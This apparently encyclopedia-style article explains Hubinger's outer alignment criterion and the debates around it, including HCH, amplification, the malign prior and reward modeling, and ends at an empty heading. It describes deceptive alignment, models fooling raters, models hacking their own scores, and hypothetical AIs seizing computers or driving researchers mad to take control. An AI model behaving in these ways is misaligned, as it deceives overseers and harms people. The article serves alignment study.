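# The outer alignment criterion in Hubinger's framework for evaluating alignment proposals

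## What the criterion asks and how its definition developed

Developers shape a machine learning system's behavior indirectly, by choosing a training objective, which is a formula that scores what the system does. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters until the score is good. The formula is called a loss if lower scores are better and a reward if higher scores are better. A training objective is outer aligned if a model that performed perfectly on it would be a model we want.

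Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made outer alignment the first of four criteria in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Hubinger defines it as whether we would like the model we got if it were actually trying to optimize for the given loss or reward. Inner alignment is about whether the training procedure can guarantee a model that really is trying to accomplish that objective. Training competitiveness is about whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is about whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger includes competitiveness because a proposal to do nothing would be quite safe but not helpful.

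### The 2019 definition

The terms "outer" and "inner" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which is about trained models that themselves search for outputs scoring well on some internal objective. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Its term for the training objective, the formula that training uses to select the model, is the base objective.

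The outer alignment problem is to close any gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. The inner alignment problem is to close any gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The problems are named for where these gaps lie. The inner gap is entirely within the machine learning system, while the outer gap is between the system and the people outside it.

The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, and it walks competently to the red objects, that is an inner failure, because the reward was for reaching doors. The same maze could produce an outer failure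 if the programmers wanted the agent to leave the building and some of the doors opened onto closets. An agent that reliably reached doors, blue or red, would then earn the reward even when it ended up in a closet.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described a version of the maze example in which a green arrow marks the end of every training maze but later appears in the middle. Watching the agent in training cannot show whether it is pursuing the arrow or the exit. By contrast, one can often find an outer alignment failure by thinking about the objective before training anything.

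### Outer aligned at optimum

The 2019 paper described outer alignment as aligning the loss function with the intended goal. "Outer alignment and imitative amplification", a 2020 post that Hubinger's overview cites for the fuller account, explains why Hubinger found this description inadequate. It is unclear what it means for a loss function to be aligned with a goal. If the goal is to maximize some quantity, the loss might have to equal that quantity multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, a standard Hubinger thought nearly impossible to meet. Whether the trained model is safe also depends on the network's architecture and the training algorithm's inductive biases (its built-in preferences for some solutions over others), as well as on the loss. We can call a loss aligned if it yields aligned models when used in a given full training scheme, but it is unclear what the word describes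 when no scheme is specified.

Hubinger still thought losses were worth studying on their own because they outlast the methods used to minimize them. The field has steadily improved at image classification, for example, even though it soon moved on from the plain convolutional networks it once used. A good objective could likewise stay useful through many changes of architecture.

The replacement definition applies to a loss function L that assigns a number L(M) to every model M. L is *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that minimizes L over all models is trying to do what we want.

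This criterion is strict mainly because of the word "every". Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded when its own camera sees no dirt, and it can do only three things. Cleaning the whole floor earns 1. Covering the camera also earns 1, since a covered camera sees no dirt. Cleaning half the floor earns 0.5. If the loss is 1 minus the reward, then ℓ* is 0 and two of the three behaviors reach it. One of them, covering the camera, is bad, so the objective fails even if a particular training run happens to produce the robot that cleans.

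If the designers instead give no reward whenever the lens is dark, cleaning the floor still earns 1 and cleaning half of it earns 0.5, but covering the camera earns 0. The only optimal behavior is then the one the designers want, so the objective passes. It passes even if training goes badly and produces a robot that cleans half the floor, because the shortfall comes from training rather than from the reward.

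The new reward passes only because the list has three items. If the list also included a robot that sweeps the dirt under the rug, the new reward would have a bad optimum too. Hubinger's definition takes the minimum over all functions from inputs to outputs. Hubinger conceded that this class is too large but kept it because it makes the definition fully general. Nobody can check such a class by listing its members. Showing that a real objective passes therefore requires an argument about what any optimal model must be like, and such arguments are hard to find.

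### Why an unreachable optimum matters

In almost any realistic setting, training never reaches the lowest possible loss. Hubinger still cares about the optimum because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about when someone optimizes it hard. An objective that works well with today's models may stop tracking the goal as later models push the loss lower. Hubinger argues that this is much less likely if we know the objective and the goal agree at the lowest possible loss, and he goes through the four types of failure in a common taxonomy of Goodhart effects.

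*Extremal* failure happens when a relation that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. When a robot's camera detects less dirt, the floor is usually cleaner, but a reading of exactly zero may mean that something is covering the lens. *Causal* failure happens when the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. Clean rooms often smell of detergent, but a robot rewarded for the smell can tip over the bottle instead of cleaning. According to Hubinger, alignment at optimum almost entirely rules out both failures, since we then know that the relation is valid and still holds at the extreme.

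*Regressional* failure arises because a high score reflects the goal plus something else, and selecting for the score selects for both. A model may pick up a proxy that mostly agrees with the objective, as redness agreed with doors. In *adversarial* failure, an agent with its own aims exploits the measure. Hubinger worries about one such case, deceptive alignment, in which a model recognizes that it is in training and performs well so that training won't change its real goal. Alignment at optimum prevents both kinds of failure in the limit, but Hubinger acknowledges that they can still appear before that limit is reached.

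For the extremal and causal types, the argument seems to me to need more than the definition provides, because the definition applies only to models that are exactly optimal. Suppose the robot's designers set a reward of 0.99 for covering the camera and 1 for cleaning. The objective passes because cleaning is the only optimum, but a training run that stops slightly short of it may well produce a robot that covers the camera. Hubinger claims only that passing makes it harder for Goodhart's law to cause problems, and warns that it doesn't guarantee alignment. The claim is most convincing for objectives on which a nearly optimal model must also behave nearly as well as an optimal one.

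### Why the definition says "trying"

One commenter on the 2020 post asked why the definition includes the word "trying", reasoning that a literally optimal model would do what we want and never fail, even innocently. Hubinger replied that some optimal models do fail innocently. The main candidate for an outer aligned objective was imitative amplification. Its optimum is HCH, an idealized tree of humans consulting one another, and humans make honest mistakes. A definition that required flawless results would therefore exclude it. Because the definition includes "trying", a model can be wrong about how to help us and still count as aligned, provided it is not working toward something else.

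Because the test is this lenient, an objective can pass it even though its optimum is unsafe through incompetence. A reviewer of Hubinger's later terminology gave the example of an AI researcher who is trying to do the right thing but unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, which could result in a catastrophe.

### Harm through a side channel

Another commenter argued that no ordinary loss function satisfies the definition if it is read literally. For any optimal model, there is a second model that gives the same output for every input but breaks into its machine's operating system while computing it. The second model has the same loss, so it is also optimal, but it is plainly not aligned. The commenter allowed one possible exception, for losses that depend on something besides the model's output.

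Hubinger answered by counting every channel through which the model affects the world as part of its output. The second model then has a different output. Hubinger added that the ways a loss can be hacked are part of its specification, so a model exploiting a security hole to rewrite its own score would be an outer alignment failure.

The answer works, but it requires the loss to score all of those channels. A loss that compares the model's whole output with a target can do this, at least in theory, because any extra activity is a departure from the target. But if the reward depends on only one result, such as how much dirt is left, a robot that cleans the floor while jamming the neighbors' radio still gets the same top score as one that only cleans.

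### Judging the whole training process

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). He defines outer alignment to mean that any system that performs well in the training environment can be relied on to perform well in deployment. Under this definition, outer alignment depends on both the objective and the training environment.

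Wentworth argued from evolution, treating natural selection as the training process and reproductive fitness as the objective. Wanting birth control pills did not reduce our ancestors' fitness, because the pills did not exist. Even a perfect optimizer in that environment could have produced people who want them, so birth control is an outer failure, because fitness in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for fitness today. Masturbation was always possible and presumably wasted some effort, so a perfect optimizer would probably have removed it, which makes it an inner failure.

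The general argument starts with a trained policy (a rule for choosing actions) that behaves badly in deployment. If the policy was optimal in training, the training setup rewarded something bad, and outer alignment failed. If it was not optimal, the optimizer failed to find an optimal policy. So once outer alignment holds, inner failures can come only from imperfect optimization. On this view, the agent that walks to red objects is an outer failure, because it earned full reward in every training maze. So is a deceptive model that behaved perfectly until its release.

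The researcher Richard Ngo objected that training can never cover everything a system will meet, so in practice every failure in deployment would count as an outer alignment failure. Hubinger replied that the definition concerns only the objective, in the limit of unlimited data. Unlimited data would include mazes with blue doors, where an agent that seeks red things does badly. That agent is not optimal, and its failure is an inner alignment failure because the reward for reaching doors is not at fault. Deception is also an inner alignment failure, because a deceptive model has to defect on some input and loses its perfect score when it does.

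Wentworth pointed out that unlimited training data need not resemble deployment, and that a defection too rare to matter in training might be common in deployment. Hubinger explained that "infinite data" covers deployment as well, and that a model that is optimal on every input cannot defect even on inputs that are rare in training. Wentworth accepted this definition as valid but doubted its usefulness. He restated the thesis as the claim that outer alignment, the absence of generalization error and full optimization together yield an aligned system.

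An example from the same discussion supports Hubinger's position. Suppose a reward function gives +100 for stepping into lava, but no training level contains lava. If the criterion considered only training data, this reward would be outer aligned, and an agent that walks into lava whenever it can would be inner aligned too. Hubinger's criterion considers all data, so the reward fails it.

However, Hubinger's usage was less settled than these replies suggest. Hubinger's overview opens with a proposal to train agents in an environment that favors cooperation and honesty. It says that whether the proposal is outer aligned depends on how the models that perform optimally in the training environment behave in deployment, which is very close to Wentworth's reading. The choice of reading matters because, on the objective-only reading, a developer with a sound reward but far too narrow training data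 meets the criterion, and the whole problem becomes one of inner alignment.

### "Perfect training and infinite data"

The exchange led directly to a new wording in Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (November 2020), which calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. The quoted phrase explicitly rules out Wentworth's reading. Maximizing paperclips, for instance, is an outer alignment problem because no amount of data would make it a good objective.

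The term "intent aligned" replaces "trying to do what we want". By Hubinger's definition, a model is intent aligned if humans would not judge anything bad or dangerous that a model would do when pursuing, without mistakes, the objective an ideal observer would infer from the original model's behavior. This makes the test more explicit, but it also makes it depend on an ideal inference procedure that nobody has.

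A footnote defines the limit as the model having optimal loss on all data points that it ever encounters. Ngo pointed out that a model only ever encounters finitely many inputs, so it could memorize the right answer to each, and asked whether the condition should cover all the inputs it *could* encounter. Hubinger declined to make this change because it would be stronger than necessary and would bring in counterfactuals that are hard to define. Another commenter still objected that if a memorizing model always achieves perfect loss and is never intent aligned, then no objective can meet the criterion.

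I think the danger here is smaller than it sounds. A robot that has memorized a thousand rooms and then enters a new one no longer has optimal loss on everything it encounters, so the criterion no longer applies to it. A robot whose memory covers every room it will ever enter gives the best response in all of them. The word "intent" is still a problem, because it is odd to say that a lookup table is trying to do anything, good or bad.

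The footnote leaves a further choice implicit. Lukas Finnveden, in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (2021), observed that "optimal performance" is undefined until someone specifies a distribution of data as well as a loss. For chess this is easy, because a program can check who won. Where people label the data, one can ask what the labeler would have said about a new input. A language model trained on internet text has no labeler, so one has to imagine some process that would have produced more text. Different processes have different optima, and Finnveden's dispute with Hubinger over whether perfect prediction is itself dangerous depends partly on which process one chooses. Hubinger conceded a related point to Ngo, that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept where the original reward is not well defined over the whole world.

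### Training stories and the 2025 gloss

In 2021 Hubinger proposed a broader framework of "training stories", in which a developer first states what sort of model training should produce and then explains why it would produce that model. Under this framework, the outer alignment test applies only when the desired model is one that optimizes the training objective, and many training stories aim for a different kind of model. For example, large language models learn by predicting text, but few people who are optimistic about them want a model that cares about predictive accuracy. They hope the model will generalize in some better way, so finding that a perfect optimizer of predictive accuracy would be unwelcome is no objection to their plan.

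*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, an Alignment Forum post, loosens the criterion differently, so that outcomes need only be good enough if one particular AI maximized its reward to the best of its abilities. Our first cleaning reward would then pass for a robot too simple to discover the camera trick, but fail again if an upgrade let the robot discover it. Alex Turner rejects the outer/inner split itself. The Center for Human-Compatible AI summarized his criticism in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023).

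By 2025 Hubinger was working at Anthropic and described the problem differently. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than you are. Hubinger attributes the difficulty to a lack of ground truth. Developers can find and correct faults when a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was acceptable, but they have no reliable way to do so when the work is too complex to follow. Hubinger judged that developers could still oversee the models of late 2025 in this way, since people could understand what the models were doing by reviewing it directly.

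The 2020 definition concerns an objective and its optima, while the 2025 gloss concerns the overseer's abilities, so the same case can pass one test and fail the other. The robot with the covered camera fails the 2020 test, but it is an easy case by the 2025 standard because someone can walk into the room, look at the floor and fix the reward. The two standards overlap when the objective consists of human judgments. If a model can find an answer that fools the judge into giving it the highest score, that answer is one of the optima, so the overseer's weakness is also a defect in the objective.

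## Imitative amplification, in which a model copies assisted humans

Imitative amplification trains a model to give the answer that a person would give when using the model as an assistant. It does not rely on people scoring the model's answers, a setup in which the model can do well by fooling them.

### How the tree grows

Hubinger uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with access to a model M. Training adjusts M to copy the answers of Amp(M). The improved M then becomes the human's assistant, and the process repeats.

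Suppose the first model, M₀, perfectly copies one person working alone, and a person may ask the assistant three subquestions. A city wants to know whether to replace a bridge. In the first round, the person asks M₀ how long the old bridge will last, what a new one would cost and where traffic would go during the work, and then answers the main question. A model M₁ that copies this person perfectly gives the answer that four people would have reached together.

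In the second round, each subquestion goes to M₁, which does the work of four people, so M₂ matches a tree of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 people. M₃ matches a tree of 40 people, and M₄ matches one of 121, with one person at the root and 3, 9, 27 and 81 people on the four levels below. The process doesn't require 121 people, because each round only needs someone to answer questions with the help of the latest model.

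Imitative amplification leads to a process that Paul Christiano describes in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it the best available way to precisely specify a person's enlightened judgment.

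It is hard to say how capable such a tree would be. A commenter asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, or about 1.1 billion people, in which each person thinks for one day and makes ten queries. Christiano guessed that they could roughly get from knowing no calculus to general relativity. The commenter doubted this, arguing that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

Real training only approaches HCH. According to the overview, reaching HCH would require a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which means infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The overview also adds inspections for deceptive or catastrophic behavior to the basic scheme. These should leave the optimum unchanged, as long as some perfect imitator of HCH can pass them.

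### Why Hubinger thinks the objective passes

For most objectives, nobody can say what a perfect model would do. A perfect imitator would give HCH's answers, so people can at least reason about the members of the tree and how they interact. Hubinger also stresses that the tree consists entirely of humans, whom the developers choose and instruct. All of the optimization should then come from those humans, not from something like memetic selection, in which the ideas that spread best prevail whether or not they are good.

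In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger added that people have solved many coordination problems before. Developers would also not have to work out in the abstract what an AI should aim for, because they could leave that question to the tree of humans.

However, choosing Hugh does not always determine what HCH is. Suppose Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever answer comes back. A model that always says "yes" then copies its assisted human perfectly, and so does a model that always says "no". The same commenter suggested a worse case, an answer that brainwashes its reader into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH can have several solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and that ruling out a bad one takes effort. These extra solutions affect the verdict because Hubinger's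 criterion requires every optimum to be safe. One remedy is to give each question a budget that falls by one at each level, and to make anyone who receives a question with a budget of zero answer alone. HCH then has only one solution for a given Hugh, though the tree is no longer unlimited.

### What could go wrong in a tree of humans

When Hubinger first made this case in 2020, one commenter replied that human society is also just a bunch of humans, yet it often does things no intelligent person would decide on. The tree could likewise behave badly even if every human in it is good.

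A single input could also corrupt the tree. Somebody might read a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, turn against the project, and pass the text to everyone they consult. A possible defense is to show each person too little text to contain an attack. But people who see so little may only be able to solve hard problems by following mechanical rules, and the tree could then run arbitrary programs that no one in it understands. Hubinger preferred to let people see more and doubted that the restricted version could do much.

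The tree can also carry out a search that nobody in it would recognize as dangerous. Suppose each of the 81 people at the bottom writes one answer, and everyone above them passes on the most convincing of the three answers they receive. The root gets the most convincing of 81 answers, although nobody has compared more than three. With twenty levels below the root, it gets the most convincing of about 3.5 billion. The answer may then be persuasive for reasons that have little to do with its truth, and the tree has the same weakness as a model trained to win human approval. One commenter thought imitation was probably the safer choice wherever people could solve a problem without such a search, but feared that many problems would require one.

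Hubinger replied to the last two worries that developers can tell people not to run arbitrary programs or searches. If the tree is useless without them, it is uncompetitive, which is a different failing from being unaligned. The cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out that this makes alignment too easy, because developers could make HCH perfectly safe by instructing everyone to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling HCH aligned therefore means little unless one also says how capable it has to be.

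Hubinger accepted the point and instead claimed that if developers take actual humans and give them careful instructions, the resulting HCH is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. Hubinger still preferred to ask about HCH for a particular human, since nobody knows what strange measures a given level of ability might require. The restated claim is much weaker than saying that HCH is safe. It fits with Christiano's earlier writing, which said that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. Christiano left open whether a prudent human could achieve both.

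### Adding rewards without changing the optimum

Some tasks may be hard to learn by copying people, so the last two proposals in the overview add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In one of them, M learns both to copy Amp(M) and to help the human earn a high reward in some environment. These aims can conflict. Suppose the total loss is the imitation loss minus the reward. A perfect imitator of HCH with an imitation loss of 0 and a reward of 5 has a total loss of −5, while a model with an imitation loss of 1 and a reward of 8 has a lower total loss of −7.

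The overview's solution is to anneal the reward, gradually reducing its weight. Once the weight falls below one third, the perfect imitator scores better than this rival. A rival closer to HCH keeps its advantage at lower weights, so HCH is guaranteed to be the optimum only when the weight reaches zero.

The other proposal trains a separate agent to maximize the reward. M learns to copy Amp(M) and to help the human predict what the agent and its environment will do. The developers then discard the agent and deploy only M. If HCH can predict both the agent and its environment perfectly, a model that imitates HCH exactly gets the lowest possible loss on both tasks, while any other model does worse at imitation. Imitating HCH is therefore optimal even if the developers never remove the prediction task.

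Hubinger also mentions the option of keeping the reward but forbidding the model to stray more than a fixed distance from HCH. Whether this is safe depends on how one measures the distance and how well HCH tolerates small changes. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, studied a similar constraint, which penalizes an agent for actions that a trusted policy would be unlikely to take. They found that this constraint stops being reliable for advanced agents when the trusted policy is only a Bayesian prediction of what someone would do.

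The penalty can fail when it relies on an imperfect predictor. If a person would never take some action, its probability is zero and the penalty for it is infinite. But a predictor trained on only part of the person's behavior can't rule the action out. If it gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9, and any larger reward makes the action worth taking. Any copy of HCH that developers can train might have this defect, although a perfect copy would not.

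*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) offers a possible remedy, an imitator designed to keep unlikely events unlikely, and gives formal bounds on its error. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, combining this imitator with the penalty should work in theory if the people it learns from never attempt the bad action. How to approximate such an imitator efficiently enough for practical use is an open question.

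### Microscope AI and the malign universal prior

Hubinger judged other kinds of prediction much more harshly than the prediction of humans. In Microscope AI, an idea from Chris Olah, developers train a model to predict some data and then study the model's internals to find out what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make their own decisions, and the model never acts. Hubinger nevertheless thought this proposal probably fails the outer alignment test, because of an argument by Christiano about perfect prediction.

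The argument starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no computer can carry out. The method predicts the next piece of data by a weighted vote among all the programs that could have produced the data so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The initial weights are called the universal prior, which differs between programming languages.

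Some short programs describe universes, and some of those universes would contain intelligent beings. These beings might realize that someone elsewhere could be using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output a stream of data in the hope that it matches what that person is observing. If it does match, the program keeps its weight in the prediction. Later, when a wrong prediction would give the beings influence over our world, they output one. Christiano claims that programs like this may have enough weight to determine the prediction, which would make the universal prior malign.

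A program's weight depends on its length. An honest program has to specify where the data come from. Suppose this takes 50 bits. The beings would only imitate data that matter to somebody's decisions, and specifying the right source within that smaller set might take 30 bits. If describing the beings takes another 15, their program is 5 bits shorter than the honest one and gets 32 times the weight.

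Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a third program, which draws directly from the important sources of data and leaves out the beings, should beat both. If defining "important" takes 10 bits, this program needs only 40 bits. The reply is persuasive if a program can define importance more briefly than it can describe a universe in which beings evolve and work out what is important for themselves, but no one has measured either length.

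Cohen and Hutter also argue that if the beings' program were the simplest explanation, people ought to believe it about their own lives. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes a similar intuition that if good reasoning suggests the data may come from a simulation, then believing so is correct and the prior is not under attack. The author was a skeptic at the time but later moved somewhat toward Christiano's view.

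### Finnveden's reply

Finnveden noticed that the overview applies the argument that perfect prediction is malign to only some of the proposals that depend on prediction. Imitating a person means predicting what they will do and then doing it, so if the argument is right, imitative amplification should fail along with Microscope AI.

Finnveden thinks both can pass. The criterion concerns a model with optimal loss on all the data it ever encounters, and a prediction that serves someone else's plans is less accurate whenever it differs from the truth. A model that answers every science question correctly cannot mislead anyone, because changing an answer would make it wrong. The danger from the malign prior is a model that predicts well in training and acts against its users afterward. This matches the pattern of deceptive alignment, so Finnveden counts it as an inner alignment problem.

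Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed, arguing more briefly that Solomonoff induction is a way of learning from limited data, while the criterion is about the optimum. With unlimited data, he argued, the malign programs lose their influence. Finnveden made an exception for predictions that affect what they predict, because a model forecasting the future might achieve its lowest loss by making forecasts that lead people to make the world more predictable.

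Finnveden is right that the overview is inconsistent. It assumes infinite data for imitative amplification but judges Microscope AI by a danger that arises when data are limited. One could instead define the right answer as whatever a universal prior predicts from the existing data, but Finnveden points out that almost nothing would then meet the outer alignment criterion, not even imitating humans.

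Another commenter thought this result meant rather little, because if outer alignment assumes correct predictions about everything a model will meet, then inner alignment has to solve the whole problem of predicting correctly. Finnveden's argument also does not refute Hubinger's separate reason for failing Microscope AI. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Hubinger said that predicting data isn't an aligned objective, since a model whose only objective was prediction would not be doing good things for the world. A perfect copy of HCH, by contrast, at least gives the answers of people who are trying to help.

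### STEM AI and instrumental goals

STEM AI is a proposal to train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns to model humans and is less able to trick them. Hubinger thinks it probably fails the test too, because in the limit the best STEM AIs would have instrumental goals that conflict with people's, rather than because of the universal prior. For example, more computers help with almost any scientific problem, but people are using them for other things.

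Shah defended this verdict in the discussion of *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, arguing that if the loss rewards the best possible science, the optimal AI would take over the world to get computers, robots and laboratories. Finnveden replied that this holds for some training setups but not for systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Seizing resources would not lower the loss of an image classifier that always gives the correct label.

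Shah thought the classifier was safe only because it had no dangerous action available, and that calling it aligned on those grounds misses the point. Suppose someone swaps the labels for cats and dogs. If the new loss is still outer aligned, the term is almost uninformative. If it isn't, the original loss wasn't either, because someone could improve its categories too.

Finnveden then considered a case in which a dangerous action does exist. A hypothetical language model could output text that would drive its researchers mad and make them hand over control of the world. If the objective is the lowest total loss over all of history, the model may do best to output that text, take over and give itself easy questions. But the text is just a wrong answer if the objective is to predict each word correctly when asked. Finnveden argued that ordinary supervised learning selects for behavior that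 fits this second objective.

Shah largely accepted this for simple training, but said an outer loop that tunes the training settings could still favor models that make their future questions easier. Shah also doubted that such a restricted setup would be useful enough. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Finnveden deliberately ignores side channels and Hubinger does not.

The overview calls its four components "necessary in any story" about building safe advanced AI. Microscope AI and STEM AI probably fail one of them, but the overview does not reject either proposal for that reason. It says both might still be safe if inspecting the model prevents the dangerous optimization from arising.

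### Later views on whether perfect imitation is safe

Hubinger has since become more optimistic about prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, suggests that predicting humans could be as safe as imitating them and could achieve more, because a model can predict people more able than any it has seen. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger lowered the estimated chance that pre-training alone causes catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. Hubinger now expects a purely predictive loss to produce a predictor rather than an agent, even in the limit, and this has held so far through large increases in scale. The 2020 overview failed Microscope AI because the model might be deceptive in that same limit.

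Cohen and Hutter defend imitation more directly. They argue that an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept human extinction if they did. They also doubt that an imitator would become deceptive. A deceptive model would need one part that works out what a human would do and another part, with its own goals, that approves the answer. During training the second part must always approve, so it adds nothing useful, and training should put it to better use. They admit that this argument about deception is not conclusive.

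Critics replied that nobody knows what people would do with the power to dominate everyone else, because nobody has had it. An imitator could end up with that power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitation does not keep AI at a human level, since models learn from almost everyone's writing and can add fast search, software tools and many copies of themselves. The problem is greater for HCH, because the past behavior of individual humans is weak evidence about how a tree of a billion of them would behave.

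Small copying errors would also matter more in a large tree. If each of our 121 copied people independently makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, the chance that none do is only about 30%. People can catch some of one another's mistakes but can also pass them on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that imperfect copies would become lethal when scaled up to vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that this was a fair objection to plain imitative amplification, and that a model that merely behaves like a trusted person is not safe to amplify.

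Hubinger also conceded in that exchange that most kinds of agent really trying to imitate something safe would develop dangerous instrumental goals, such as getting more computing power to imitate it better. He hoped to avoid this with an agent that cares only about its own outputs and not about the state of the world. Cohen and Hutter think the danger is unlikely to arise, because nothing inside an imitator would have seen its choices affect anything beyond the computation it is part of. Their argument applies to a system that only predicts, and it weakens once developers add rewards for results in the outside world.

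## Approval and reward modeling, in which a model is trained to be rated highly

People can often recognize a good answer that they could not have written. Several proposals in Hubinger's overview therefore train a model on scores instead of having it copy human answers. Such a model can find ideas that no human would have had, but its optimum is whatever scores highest, which is hard to predict.

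### An environment that rewards cooperation

The overview's first proposal, reinforcement learning in a world that rewards cooperation and honesty, is meant to mimic the evolutionary pressures that made humans cooperative. Designers can also reward agents directly for following human instructions.

If agents earn energy for each instruction they follow, an agent that wants to help people will behave the same way as one that only wants energy, and both will earn the same reward. They will behave differently when disobedience would bring in more energy, for example after an agent gains control of the supply. If that never happens in training, both agents are optimal there, although only the one that wants to help people is safe.

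Hubinger raises the possibility that agents might follow instructions only because doing so helps them acquire resources. He also worries that agents could learn to cooperate with one another but not with humans, much as people might not cooperate with very different aliens. He gives no verdict on the proposal because it is so hard to work out what behavior would win in a complex world with many agents.

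### Why the limit of approval is not HCH

Like imitative amplification, approval-based amplification uses an assisted human. But here the human rates the model's answer with help from an earlier version of the model, and training pushes the model toward the highest rating.

Suppose M₀ is the first model. M₁ learns to give the answers that a person assisted by M₀ rates highest, and M₂ learns to give the answers that a person assisted by M₁ rates highest. M₃ then gives the answer a person would rate highest after consulting M₂. But M₂'s advice is whatever a person assisted by M₁ would have rated highest, and so on down to M₀.

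The limit is a tree that alternates between people and models that maximize approval, rather than the answer that HCH would approve of most. Each model maximizes approval from a different part of the tree. Predicting the tree's behavior requires knowing how all of these models behave, and Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that they are safe.

Suppose the model can give one of three answers to the city's question about replacing its bridge:

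| Answer | Quality | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| A sound but difficult engineering analysis | 9 | 7 |
| A persuasive argument with a hidden error | 2 | 9 |
| The answer the human would have written | 5 | 6 |

Approval training selects the persuasive error, which has a quality of 2, while imitation returns the human's own answer, which has a quality of 5. If an assistant could explain the analysis well enough to raise the analysis's approval rating to 10, approval training would select it and do much better than imitation. But the optimum is the highest-rated of all possible answers, so a single overrated answer is enough to make the result bad.

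The assistant could also make matters worse, because it was itself selected for pleasing a human and may endorse the error instead of exposing it. Hubinger notes that approval training directly rewards a model for fooling people, which could also make it more likely to hide facts from them when they inspect it. But training for approval might also produce a more helpful assistant, and so a better overseer.

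One possible repair is to have the human write an answer first, then rate how close the model's answer is to it. The human's own answer then gets the top rating, and the limit is HCH again. Hubinger doubted that this would work, because the human still sees the model's answer before rating it, and a persuasive answer could change how the human compares the two. Even if the repair works, it gives up the main attraction of approval, since the model is no longer rewarded for finding a better answer than the human's.

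A commenter on Hubinger's 2020 post suggested restricting the answers instead. Automated checks could discard any answer outside a safe class, and a skeptical judge could quickly reject anything they did not understand. In the bridge example, though, a skeptical judge might reject the difficult analysis and keep the error if it is easy to follow.

### Narrow and recursive reward modeling

In reward modeling, a person gives feedback on some of an agent's behavior, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The agent then trains to maximize the predicted reward, so people do not have to rate everything it does. As the agent's behavior changes, people judge the new behavior and the reward model learns from their corrections. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, is a common form of this method.

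The overview's narrow version of reward modeling confines the agent to one kind of task, adds a detector that halts it in unfamiliar situations, and lets people inspect the internals of both the agent and the reward model. For this proposal to be outer aligned, the reward model must be correct, in the limit, in every situation the agent classifies as familiar. A robot trained in homes can safely have a poor reward model for hospitals if it stops before entering one. If it classifies the hospital as a large home, it will pursue a reward that nobody has checked there.

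Hubinger leaves the outer alignment verdict open because it depends on several factors that interact during training. The person's feedback has to be good, the detector has to work, and the agent must not be able to trick the person into thinking it is doing well. The reward model might also start optimizing on its own.

Recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks that people cannot judge without help. To train an agent that plans bridges, developers might first train one agent to check cost estimates and another to check structural calculations. A person would then use both to give feedback on whole plans. The resulting planner could later help someone judge plans for a transport network.

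The limit is again a tree of people and models, except that each model maximizes a reward learned from the person below it. Hubinger calls the safety of this tree a very open question, since it depends on many separate reward-modeling processes whose limits nobody knows. For example, if a model that checks costs has learned the wrong reward, the person relying on it gives bad feedback to the model that plans.

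Learned rewards can also cover long sequences of actions, which lets agents learn long-term strategies that approval of single answers would not encourage. But if the models in the tree have different goals for the final result, they could compete for control of it.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute raise the more practical doubt that splitting up a hard judgment may leave parts that are still hard to judge. They think the split is useful as long as each part is easier than the whole, but it is unknown whether this holds for alignment research.

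Recombining the parts is also difficult because their errors may be correlated. Suppose ten checks each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw in a system. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 50%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including recursive reward modeling, have no good way to handle such correlations.

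### What a learned reward can and cannot recover

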